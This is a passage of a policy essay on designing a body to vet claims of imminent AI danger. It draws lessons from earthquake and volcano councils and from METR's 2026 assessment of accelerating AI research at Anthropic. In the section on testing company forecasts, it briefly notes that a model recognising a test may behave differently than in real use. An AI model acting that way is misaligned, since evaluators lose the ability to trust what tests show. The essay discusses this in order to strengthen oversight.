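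Seismologists have not settled whether that assumption is right. In March 2026 Morgan Page told the California council that earthquakes near known major faults are not statistically larger than those elsewhere, according to the minutes in CEPEC's *Public Meeting Notice* (2026). Page added that fault-based models depart from the Gutenberg–Richter law and are sensitive to uncertainty about the distance to the fault. Slides from a National Academies presentation list this question and the swarm's duration as the two major uncertainties in the 2016 forecast. Swarms are driven by processes such as fluid moving through rock or a fault creeping silently, according to *Bombay beach event demonstrates difficulties in earthquake swarm forecasting* (2017), so forecasters cannot count on them to fade like ordinary aftershocks.

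A council that reports only "0.03% to 1%" hides this disagreement from the people it advises. It would be more useful to say that the probability is near the bottom of the range if the usual law holds and near the top if major faults are an exception. An AI body could likewise name the assumption that separates its high estimate from its low one, however it combines its members' probabilities.

### Whether these probabilities mean anything

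Some statisticians think earthquake probabilities rest on very weak foundations. David Freedman and Philip Stark argued this using a USGS forecast for the San Francisco Bay Area, and Luen and Stark summarise the argument. In their view, the standard interpretations of probability do not make sense for earthquakes, especially large ones. Large earthquakes are too rare for anyone to tell a good model from a bad one. Modellers therefore infer the rate of large earthquakes from the rate of small ones, using rules of thumb that generally come from other parts of the world and may not fit a small region.

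To show that the 1% figure for Bombay Beach was too high, for example, a sceptic would need to observe roughly 300 such swarms in a row with no great earthquake. If the true chance after each swarm were 1%, a quiet run that long would still have about a 5% chance of occurring, which is the usual threshold for rejecting a figure statistically. CEPEC knew of similar clusters nearby in 2001 and 2009. At that pace, collecting 300 would take about two thousand years.

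Seismologists' best way to test forecasts is *prospective testing*. Modellers submit their forecasts before the earthquakes happen, and an independent group locks them and scores them when the forecast period ends, so nobody can adjust a forecast to fit the earthquakes it is tested on. Researchers ran a five-year test of this kind in California from 2006, comparing rival forecasts of earthquakes of about magnitude 5 and above. About thirty occurred, enough to show that some forecasts were better than others. An international project, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, has since run similar tests elsewhere.

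This is a good answer for moderate earthquakes. It doesn't fully work for the largest ones, because a model that does well at magnitude 5 may be wrong about magnitude 7, and earthquakes that large are too rare to test it within most people's lifetimes. Freedman and Stark's objection therefore still applies to the earthquakes that officials worry about most. A council can still use probabilities, but it should say which parts of a figure have passed a prospective test and which are extrapolation.

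Forecasts of what AI models will be able to do can be tested quickly, because companies release new models every few months. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe, like forecasts of a great earthquake, are hard to test quickly. AI forecasters also have no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate.

### Applying the tests to METR's findings about Anthropic

The day after METR published its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, Cotra (2026) drew on it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that if the acceleration of AI research feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view, and had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. A vetting body asked about this claim would have to distinguish METR's measurements, METR's inferences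 and Cotra's extrapolation.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR compared recent progress on well-specified tasks with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. METR judged overall that the rate had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine benchmark scores. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

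That interval understates the uncertainty because it does not cover the choice of method. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

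METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which included training metrics, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's results. The internal models' scores mattered a great deal because, as Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. That argument is hard to sustain once the internal models are included.

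Anthropic's redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow the company down. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A panel reading the public version would therefore know what kind of evidence was missing, but not how strong it was or which conclusion each piece supported.

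The proposed mechanism is that AI systems write code and run experiments, which helps researchers build better AI systems sooner. METR said it could confidently rule out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the current acceleration (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which is a share of the speed-up and not an 80% chance that AI is the cause.

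Cotra worked out what the mechanism would require, which gives a panel something to check. Progress depends on both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the overall rate requires methods to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress in methods depends on the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Cotra then allowed for good ideas becoming harder to find and arrived at roughly ten times, which means Anthropic's researchers would be doing about ten days' work each day.

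That is a surprising result, and a panel could look for independent signs of it. Cotra notes that it fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelve times. But self-reports are poor evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it concluded that a staff survey on model use was of little help in judging the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". A tenfold speed-up is compatible with that only if people using AI as a tool can become extremely productive.

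Nobody has a long track record of measuring this kind of acceleration, but a panel could still look at what people had expected. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A result that contradicts the investigators' expectations deserves somewhat more weight than one that confirms them, because the investigators are less likely to have gone looking for it.

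Forecasters who accepted METR's figures changed their views sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a "superhuman AI researcher" as, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo had previously expected this sooner than anyone else in their group, giving it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After METR's report, the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A panel should not count these forecasts as separate evidence, because they largely follow from METR's estimate and would be wrong if it were wrong.

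There is no real base rate for an AI company doubling its pace with the help of its own product, but Bayes' rule still helps separate the question of whether progress has sped up from the question of what caused it. The benchmark record is much more likely if progress has sped up than if it hasn't, so it is strong evidence of acceleration. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because an unusually slow earlier period or a change in how Anthropic tunes its models could have produced a similar curve. Most of the evidence about the cause is in the redacted material, and a panel cannot assign a likelihood ratio to evidence it has not seen. It can only ask how likely METR would be to reach this conclusion if the conclusion were false. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, which helps its credibility, but it depends on them for access, and its team had some disagreements.

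The table sets out how far a panel could get using the public version alone.

| Part of the claim | Public evidence | What a panel could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's models are improving faster on well-specified tasks** | Benchmark estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate | Probably true, but the size is uncertain |
| **Progress is faster on messier, real-world work too** | Very little | Unknown |
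| **AI is the main cause** | METR's judgement, and its finding that computing power was not responsible | Plausible, but the panel would be relying on METR |
| **Nothing will soon slow the acceleration** | METR found no clear bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis | The panel could not check this |
| **Superintelligence will arrive within a year** | Cotra's extrapolation | Not established, because it needs the acceleration to compound |
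| **A specific harm will follow by a specific date** | None | There is no prediction to judge |

A panel could dismiss the alarm as only about benchmarks if it stopped at the first row, or declare an emergency if it skipped to the fifth. An honest panel would conclude that the acceleration is probably real and that the redacted evidence could change the assessment of everything below it in the table. That possibility would be a good reason to demand the full report, even though the full report left METR's own researchers uncertain.

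The answer also depends on how the question is worded. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must be *plausibly* attributable to AI. Cotra thought METR's report showed that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. The company said in its amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A panel could find AI a plausible cause without finding it the probable one, so it should not treat the company's announcement as an answer to the panel's own question.

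Testing a company's forecasts against later results could get around some of the secrecy. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results. A vetting body could ask the company to submit sealed forecasts like these, along with the results it would have expected at the old rate of progress. When the model was ready, the body would compare both with the actual scores, without publishing anything that might help a competitor. The body would need to choose difficult tasks, since Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many existing benchmarks. It would also need evidence from ordinary use, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in the real world.

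Such an arrangement would have to be in place before the alarm. METR's assessment took more than six person-months of work over eleven weeks. CEPEC could give California a range the morning after the Bombay Beach swarm began because seismologists had already built the models and had decades of earthquake records.

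## Who should sit on the body

The choice of members can change a panel's answer. CEPEC's range for the 2016 Bombay Beach swarm was wide mainly because seismologists disagree about how earthquakes near major faults behave. If all the members had taken the same side, Cal OES might have received a single figure near one end of that range, without learning that other experts would have given a very different one.

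A panel needs a mix of people, but it also has to guard against members who would gain from a particular answer. These aims conflict in AI because many of the people who best understand the newest models work for the companies that make them, own shares in those companies or depend on those companies for access to the models.

### How three existing panels choose their members

The table compares NEPEC, CEPEC and the EU's scientific panel on AI. The rules come mainly from USGS's *Call for Nominations for the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (2019), the by-laws in Cal OES's *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council Planning Meeting* (2025) and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). NEPEC's rules date from before it became a subcommittee, but its current membership still fits them.

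| | NEPEC | CEPEC | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | Up to 12; 11 in 2026 | Up to nine voting members, plus one without a vote | Up to 60; 60 in 2026 |
| **Who chooses members** | The director of the USGS | A nominating subcommittee recommends candidates | The European Commission, after an open call |
| **Term** | Three years | Cal OES keeps a record of each member's term | Two years, renewable |
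| **Chair** | Someone from outside the USGS (older rule) | The State Geologist | A member whom the panel recommends and the Commission appoints |
| **Government employees** | At most half may be federal employees (older rule); four of the 11 work for the USGS | Five of the ten people on the council | No set share; most members are academics |
| **Conflicts of interest** | No specific rule in the 2019 call | No specific rule in the 2025 presentation | No job or contract with an AI provider; public declarations of interests |
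| **Fields** | Seismic sciences, hazard forecasting, public response to forecasts | Seismology, geology, geophysics | Model evaluation, risk assessment, cybersecurity, misuse, computing power and others |

General ethics laws may still apply to the two earthquake councils. But neither had much need for a rule like the EU's, because few seismologists work for companies that would lose money if a council issued a warning.

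The bigger worry for NEPEC is its closeness to the agency it advises. USGS scientists know the agency's data and models, so they can start work at once, but they may have to judge their colleagues' work, as happened with the Peru and Parkfield predictions. The outside chair and the cap on federal employees limit this risk while keeping the expertise. Congress was stricter with another committee, which advises on the national earthquake programme. *42 USC 7704* bars federal employees from that committee, a rule that would remove more than a third of NEPEC's present members.

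California made the opposite choice. The State Geologist chairs its council and, as a full-time official, can respond within hours even if the council can't meet. The drawback is that a state employee leads the discussion and signs the findings that go to another state office. This is a bigger problem for AI, since a government may want its AI industry to grow or may use the models itself. NEPEC had a useful compromise in 2012, when USGS listed Terry Tullis of Brown University as chair and one of the agency's own officials as co-chair. An AI body could copy this and let the official call an emergency meeting if the chair can't be reached.

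### Small panels and large ones

CEPEC needs to reach only a few people to start work. According to its November 2025 minutes, the chair, the vice-chair and two members who have served on the council in the past, Greg Beroza and Morgan Page, first decide whether an event needs the whole council. They add a specialist depending on where the earthquake is. If the full council meets, a quorum is a majority of its members, which is five people if eight are serving.

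But a council of nine has gaps in its expertise. CEPEC is responsible for eruptions as well as earthquakes, but in November 2025 it had no volcano expert. Diego Melgar, a member, suggested filling the vacant seat with one. The following March, the council set up a subcommittee to find candidates, with a term of up to two years. If a Californian volcano had shown signs of erupting in the meantime, the chair would have had to bring in an outside expert.

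With 60 members, the EU panel can cover far more subjects, but a formal warning needs a majority of the whole panel, or 31 people. The regulation makes this easier by letting the Commission appoint a lead author and two contributors for a task, so that three people do most of the work. It also allows the panel's rules to include a "silence procedure", in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. This is quick, but a warning would carry little weight if it passed only because most members hadn't responded.

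National quotas account for part of the EU panel's size. The regulation calls for at least one and at most three experts from each of the 27 EU countries and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if qualified people apply. The minimums alone can fill 30 seats. At least four-fifths of members must come from these countries. The quotas protect smaller states from a panel drawn entirely from a few large ones, and may make national authorities more willing to trust its advice.

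An obvious objection to national quotas is that knowledge of advanced AI is spread unevenly across Europe. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, wrote that member states had pressed the Commission into accepting the quotas, and doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply a suitable expert. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, wanted the Commission to use its power to leave out a country when including it would weaken the panel's expertise. The Commission hardly used that power. Its published list includes nationals of every EU country, Iceland and Norway, and leaves out only Liechtenstein. Eleven members come from elsewhere, among them the biosecurity specialists Cassidy Nelson of Australia and Jassi Pannu of Canada. The list doesn't show whether the quotas kept out better candidates.

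Short terms make sense because expertise in this field goes out of date quickly. However, the Commission appointed all 60 members in June 2026, so their terms will all end at about the same time in 2028. If the Commission renewed few of them, the panel would lose nearly everyone who had handled an alarm. Staggered terms would prevent this with almost no downside.

### Which fields an AI body needs

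NEPEC's 2019 call invited experts in how the public responds to forecasts, as well as seismologists. Blanpied and Arrowsmith describe the current membership similarly, but add expertise in how "stakeholders", such as the agencies and businesses that use a forecast, respond to it. A correct probability is of little use if people ignore it or react to it in dangerous ways, and seismology cannot predict how they will respond. James Goltz told CEPEC in March 2026 that the possible consequences make more of an impression on emergency managers than a bare probability does.

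Inviting such experts doesn't ensure that they get seats. Most of NEPEC's present members are earth scientists. Sara McBride, a specialist in disaster communication, sits on CEPEC's communications subcommittee, but the roll calls from March 2026 don't list McBride among the voters. That arrangement has some merit, because the chance of an earthquake doesn't depend on how people will react to hearing about it, and a member who fears panic might be tempted to understate it. A response expert can help most with describing the consequences and choosing the wording, and neither task requires a vote on the probability.

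An AI body would need people from several fields to assess a claim like the earlier example, that a new model could black out part of a country within 90 days of release. A specialist in model evaluation can judge whether the tests were sound. A penetration tester can tell whether the replica resembled a real power company's system, and a grid engineer knows whether losing that system would cut off anyone's electricity. A forecaster with a good record on other questions would ask how often an ability like this leads to an attack within three months. An emergency manager can say what a utility could do about it by the end of the week.

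To assess a claim about a biological weapon, the body would need different people, including someone who has done the relevant laboratory work, because an inexperienced person can fail even with correct written instructions.

The EU panel covers much of this. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) lists eight areas, including cyber offence, risk assessment and the security of AI companies, and counts forecasting as part of evaluation. None of the areas covers emergency management or public response to warnings, and incident response appears only among the measures that AI companies might take. These omissions are understandable for a panel that mainly supports the enforcement of a law, but a body that vets claims of imminent danger should include expertise in both emergency management and public response.

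### Experts with ties to AI companies

CEPEC's by-laws give seats to the institutions that run California's seismic network, so the people who hold the data help judge it. An AI body that copied this would give seats to frontier developers, who would then vote on whether their own products were dangerous.

The simplest alternative is to exclude anyone with a tie to the industry. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, urged the Commission to do this in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). It argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks, and that nobody could reliably manage the resulting conflicts of interest. It also warned that companies could get decisions overturned in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, citing a pharmaceutical case from March 2024. The legal point is strong, because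 a company facing an expensive restriction will look for any flaw in the process that led to it.

Excluding people with industry ties may also remove people the panel badly needs. Zenner points out that the best AI researchers often have some contact with the industry, through grants, policy work or contracts to test models. Zenner considers this acceptable if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. This arrangement might satisfy a scientist, but it is less likely to satisfy a judge, or a member of the public who learns that the expert who drafted a reassuring opinion had been working for the company concerned.

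The EU chose a partial exclusion. During their term, members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. If the ban covered every contract, a researcher who paid for a chatbot subscription might be ineligible. The ban also applies only to the experts themselves, not to their employers. The EU panel includes Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR, an organisation whose access to Anthropic rests on an agreement between the two. His membership isn't improper, and few people know more about testing these models. But it shows that a ban on jobs and contracts does little to address dependence on access. An evaluator who takes no money may still hesitate to anger a company that could refuse access next time.

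For ties that fall short of the ban, the EU requires candidates to declare relevant jobs, consultancy and research support from the past five years, shares worth more than €10,000 in any one company, and the interests of close family. Research support includes non-monetary help, which could cover early access to a model, although the form doesn't mention such access. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints, so outsiders can check for bias. A declared interest doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, which keeps the pool of candidates large.

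Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Haeck (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*, reported objections when the Commission chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of the industrial company Siemens, as an adviser on industrial uses of AI, although his position was already public. In an emergency, a body doesn't have time to spend its first day defending its members.

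*Recusal* means that a member steps aside from a matter in which they have an interest. The Commission can exclude an EU panel member from particular meetings, drafting work or votes and still use their expertise for everything else. Under the charter quoted in NEHRP's *Advisory Committee on Earthquake Hazards Reduction*, only members without a conflict in the matter are counted when setting a quorum, so the committee can still act when several people step aside. But if eight of 11 members did so, two of the remaining three would make a quorum.

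Recusal works best when a member's interest is in one company and the claim concerns another, unrelated one. This is rare in AI. Someone who owns shares in one developer could gain from an alarm about a competitor, or lose if the alarm led to restrictions on the whole industry. A claim about the general pace of AI progress might require every member with industry ties to step aside. The body should at least decide in advance who would step aside for which kinds of claim, because it won't have time once an alarm arrives.

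Former employees know much of what current ones do, including which logs a company keeps and whom to ask for them. The EU panel has at least two, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, both formerly of OpenAI. EU rules require no waiting period between leaving a developer and applying. A long wait would weaken old loyalties, but after two years a former employee may know little about the current models. Former staff may also still own shares, and waiting doesn't remove that conflict of interest. It would be better to require a wait of perhaps six months to a year and bar anyone who doesn't sell their shares.

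Current employees could still give evidence as non-voting witnesses. The EU panel can hold hearings with interested parties if at least three members ask for one, but the Commission must publish the participants and conclusions. Publishing these would be awkward if the hearing concerned an unfixed security weakness. Witnesses also choose what to emphasise, and the first person to explain a complicated log often shapes how everyone else reads it. The panel should put its own questions to the company, also hear from an outside specialist, and deliberate after both have left.

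The EU also has a separate Advisory Forum where companies and campaigners can put their case. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones. Giving advocates a place to argue openly makes it easier to keep them off the panel that weighs the evidence.

The best arrangement is probably to reserve votes for people with no current job, paid contract or shares in the AI industry, admit former staff after a short wait, and hear current staff as witnesses. The body could still treat independence as a matter of degree when it calls in outside specialists. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and their freedom from a developer's managerial,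 financial or operational influence. Even with these rules, the body will depend on companies' goodwill for access until it can obtain evidence without it.

### Members known to be alarmed or sceptical

Experts can be biased without having any money at stake. Someone who has warned of catastrophe for ten years, or who is a well-known sceptic, may find it hard to reach a finding that contradicts their public position. The EU form partly addresses this by requiring candidates to disclose any post they held in the past five years in which they defended an opinion in the panel's field.

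Rejecting everyone with a published opinion would leave mostly people who had not thought much about the subject. Earthquake councils have included people with published views. David Jackson, who set out demanding standards for judging prediction methods in 1996, was a member of NEPEC in 2012. The EU panel includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, and its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has long studied catastrophic risks at Cambridge. Their expertise is a good reason to include them, but a sceptic could fairly ask whether anyone equally prominent on the panel would argue the other side.

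Giving each camp an equal number of seats could work badly, though it would look fair. Suppose three members of a nine-person panel always vote that a danger is real, and three always vote that it isn't. The other three decide every case, since either side needs only two of them for a majority. Officials learn nothing from the six fixed votes, which would be the same whatever the evidence. Members whom a government picks to represent a camp may also feel that changing their minds would betray it.

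One useful criterion for choosing members is whether they have changed their minds in response to evidence. Before appointing anyone, a government could ask candidates for written probabilities on a few questions that will be settled within months, and ask what would lead them to revise those probabilities. It could use the answers to check whether the candidates held a reasonable range of views, and later to see whose judgement had been good.

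The government might also choose members whose views suit it. The USGS director appoints the members of NEPEC, which advises the USGS, and the Commission appoints the panel that advises its own AI Office. An official who preferred not to hear alarms could fill either body with sceptics, and one who wanted stricter rules could fill it with people who are easily alarmed. The 2019 call let individuals, employers and professional associations nominate candidates for NEPEC, but left the final choice to the director. An AI body would be harder to stack if scientific academies drew up a shortlist and the government had to choose from it.

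## How to treat outsiders, insiders who speak out and dissenting experts

Many people with something to say about a danger will not be on the body that vets it, however carefully the government chooses its members. Some will be amateurs with a theory and a large following. Others will be company staff who have seen the evidence and could lose their jobs for describing it. Experts on the body may also disagree with its finding and want the public to know.

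### Iben Browning's earthquake

Iben Browning was a business consultant from New Mexico with a doctorate in zoology and a $225-a-year newsletter. From 1988 he told audiences that a damaging earthquake could strike the middle of the United States in early December 1990. He never formally presented the prediction to seismologists, so a NEPEC working group later pieced it together from his scattered statements. The prediction was a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 around New Madrid, Missouri, on 2 or 3 December, give or take two days. Browning expected a slightly stronger than usual pull from the Sun and Moon to set off a fault that was already under great stress.

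*Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) describes why people took Browning's prediction seriously. Great earthquakes had struck the New Madrid area in 1811 and 1812, and Browning claimed to have predicted the one that damaged San Francisco in October 1989. But a tape of his talk showed that he had mentioned only several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more somewhere in the world, and perhaps a volcano or two, around 16 October. About 110 earthquakes that large occur worldwide each year, or roughly two a week.

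The claim became harder to dismiss when David Stewart took it up. Stewart had a doctorate in geophysics, directed an earthquake centre at Southeast Missouri State University and had recently been executive director of the Central United States Earthquake Consortium (CUSEC), which works on earthquake preparedness across the region. On 18 June 1990 he sent seismologists and officials a 13-page memo vouching for Browning's record. He never quite endorsed the prediction, but he told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that the method deserved "serious and thorough consideration". On 21 July the paper ran the story under the headline "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously", and newspapers across the region repeated the story.

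CUSEC had asked NEPEC for an evaluation on 18 May. The council declined because it considered the prediction scientifically insignificant, as it had most of the 300 or so predictions it had received. The USGS did not ask the council for a full evaluation until 20 September. Six days later a magnitude 4.7 earthquake shook the area. Earthquakes of that size strike there every few years, but Browning's daughter had warned in June of foreshocks in October, and national magazines picked up the story.

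The working group then finished its report in less than two weeks. The report came out on 18 October and rejected the prediction point by point. The tidal pull on 3 December would be 0.6% stronger than at a peak in December 1982 and 0.7% weaker than at one in December 1964, and no significant earthquake had struck on either date. The normal chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake near New Madrid in any two days was about 1 in 60,000. Browning's prediction covered a wider range of dates and sizes, but raising the chance to 50% would still take evidence thousands of times more likely to appear if such an earthquake was coming than if it wasn't. Three days after the report came out, two newspapers revealed that Stewart had promoted a psychic's prediction of a North Carolina earthquake in 1976.

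Schools kept announcing closures at a growing rate. Some closed because their state funding depended on attendance and they expected many pupils to stay at home, so even a head teacher who thought Browning was wrong had a reason to close. Up to 40,000 pupils missed school in Missouri alone on 3 December, and the state's homeowners paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake insurance. More than 30 television and radio trucks parked in New Madrid, a town of about 3,300 people. The earthquake did not come, and none of magnitude 6 or greater struck anywhere in the world between 25 November and 10 December.

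### Whether an earlier answer would have helped

Spence and colleagues conclude that ignoring a widely publicised prediction risks letting it spread unchallenged, and that NEPEC's answer in October came too late. Their best evidence comes from Memphis, where the state university enclosed a rebuttal with the preparedness literature it sent out and the public seemed calmer than elsewhere. They admit this is a subjective impression, and one of the four, Arch Johnston, directed the university's earthquake centre. Some seismologists had spoken out earlier. Robert Herrmann, another of the four, called the prediction "alarmist and irresponsible" in January. But emergency managers had no official finding to cite, so each decided alone what to tell the public. Some handed out survival advice without mentioning that seismologists rejected the prediction, and readers took the advice as confirmation.

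The opposite worry is that official attention makes a weak claim look respectable. Stewart's role supports this, because his call for serious study of the claim was enough for reporters to present a debate between two schools of science. School closures sped up after NEPEC reported, but that is poor evidence that the report backfired, because the predicted date was getting closer and NBC broadcast a two-part drama about a great Los Angeles earthquake in November.

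NEPEC could have answered Browning without giving him a platform. The working group relied mainly on his own statements, tidal calculations and the earthquake record, which it could have assembled as easily in May as in October. If a rule had required the council to answer any question from an emergency agency in writing within two weeks, CUSEC would have had its answer by 1 June, before Stewart wrote his memo.

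The International Association of Volcanology and Chemistry of the Earth's Interior (IAVCEI) has since recommended a graded response. *Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises* (Newhall, Aramaki and colleagues, 1999) advises scientists to ignore most warnings from pseudo-scientists. If a warning causes serious public anxiety, scientists should publish a careful rebuttal of its main points. They should convene a panel only in extreme cases, and the guidance cites the Browning affair as an example. Italian officials faced a similar choice in 2009 over Giampaolo Giuliani's earthquake warnings, which relied on radon gas.

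The guidance also warns against attacking the claimant, whereas Spence and colleagues wanted scientists to explain that Browning was unqualified. A body can reasonably publish a claimant's record of past predictions, because it is evidence about the claimant's method, and leave other biographical details to journalists.

Browning's claim was easy to refute because tides and past earthquakes are public knowledge. An outsider's claim about an AI model may depend on logs that only the company has. If the company won't share them, the body should report that it could not check the claim. Calling the claim unfounded would be a guess, and sometimes a bad one, because some outsiders are victims of the incidents they report, as Hugging Face was when it reported the July 2026 intrusion.

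### The experts who disagreed over Guadeloupe

Almost every seismologist rejected Browning's prediction, but on Guadeloupe, a French island in the Caribbean, the leading experts opposed one another. Small earthquakes under the island's volcano, La Soufrière, became more frequent in 1975. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) puts the normal rate at 15 a month and counts 296 between 13 November and 30 December. The head of the local observatory warned the prefect, who represented the French state on the island, that an eruption might follow. On 8 July 1976 the volcano began to throw out steam and ash.

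Haroun Tazieff, a volcanologist famous in France for his films, inspected the volcano and said the explosions were only steam and the towns below were safe. Other scientists feared magma was rising. One team reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would be a sign of new magma. Claude Allègre, who ran the Paris institute responsible for the observatory, sided with those who took the danger seriously. An eruption on nearby Martinique had killed almost 30,000 people in 1902. In mid-August the prefect ordered more than 70,000 people to leave their homes.

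The two men and their supporters argued in the press for months, and Allègre removed Tazieff as the institute's head of volcanology. In November the French government brought in an international committee of scientists led by the American geophysicist Frank Press. The committee was not convinced that the ash contained fresh magma and thought the danger had eased. The last people went home around the start of December, after more than three months away. The steam explosions ended the following March without a major eruption.

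Tazieff was right about the outcome, but the evacuation may still have been a reasonable decision. Hincks and colleagues tested this by applying a Bayesian belief network, which links possible causes to the signs they would produce, to the readings available in 1976. A box for rising magma, for example, might have arrows to boxes for earthquakes, gas and ash. Komorowski explains in *Improving crisis decisionmaking at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* that experts supplied the probabilities connecting the boxes. The researchers then used Bayes' rule to work backwards from the readings to the likely state of the volcano and the chance of an eruption.

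For 31 August 1976, the network gave roughly a 50% chance of no eruption and a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption or blast. A sensible government could evacuate on those odds, and Tazieff had no good grounds for being so sure. The experts who supplied the probabilities knew that no eruption had come. Hindsight often distorts this sort of exercise, but here it should have lowered their estimates of the chance of an eruption, so it probably doesn't explain the high figure.

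The length of the dispute is harder to defend. Much of it was about whether some grains of glass were fresh. Independent laboratories could have examined them within days or weeks, but the committee met about three months after the evacuation began. When experts disagree this sharply, a vetting body should identify the observation they disagree about and have someone who has not taken a side examine it.

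### One official voice or several

Newhall and colleagues cite Guadeloupe as a case where estimates of danger led to heated debate. To avoid such disputes, they want scientists to speak publicly "with a single scientific voice". A crisis team should collect its members' probabilities, combine them into a joint forecast and send one or two spokespeople to the press. Everyone who contributes agrees to support the result. Visiting scientists should ask before they travel and refer reporters to the local team. Otherwise, Newhall and colleagues argue, officials may delay decisions or follow whichever scientist has more media appeal.

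The guidance allows some dissent. If scientists can't agree, a neutral leader can present their differences in public. A visitor who feels morally obliged to contradict the team should first ask it to acknowledge the opposing view and let both sides explain themselves at the same time. If the team refuses, the visitor has to weigh the benefit of speaking out against the damage to everyone's credibility.

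In *Role of science and independent research during volcanic eruptions*, Geist and Garcia (2000) objected that the guidance treated outside scientists as a burden. They argued that nobody can plan where the next discovery will come from. When the side of Mount St Helens collapsed in 1980, many of the important observations and photographs came from people outside the official team, some of them not scientists. Making such people wait for an invitation could deprive a hazards team of expertise and of views it hadn't considered. Geist and Garcia also complained that the guidance named no specific cases, so readers couldn't tell whether it described common problems or a few personality clashes.

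The subcommittee that wrote the guidance said in its *Reply* (2000) that every problem it described had arisen at least twice. It still declined to name any cases, because it feared endless arguments over the details. The case for a single voice therefore depends on the word of people with long experience of volcanic crises. Their experience gives their claims some weight, but nobody else can check those claims.

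The two sides were closer in practice than they sounded. Geist and Garcia agreed that scientists outside the team should not issue their own warnings. They thought outsiders would be less likely to go to the press if they could argue their case inside the team. The subcommittee agreed that officials deserve to know the main points of disagreement, and it acknowledged the dangers of censorship.

IAVCEI set up a group in 2013 to update the guidance. Giordano explains in *Document by the IAVCEI Task Group on Crisis Protocols* that the group broadened its scope after the L'Aquila earthquake and the trial of scientists that followed. The group published *Toward IAVCEI guidelines on the roles and responsibilities of scientists* in April 2016. IAVCEI says the newer guidelines cover, among other topics, scientists' relationships with governments and the media, and their liability for the outcomes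 of official decisions. Liability makes the single voice less attractive to the people it speaks for, because an expert who privately thought a reassuring statement was wrong, and might have to defend it in court, will want a record of their objection.

An AI body can have one spokesperson without claiming that all its members agree. It should be stricter than the volcanologists about who announces a finding, because a contradictory post from a well-known member would reach millions of people within hours. But it should not ask members to support a combined probability that they think is wrong. They can agree that the procedure was fair and still put their own figure on record.

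### Company staff who raise an alarm

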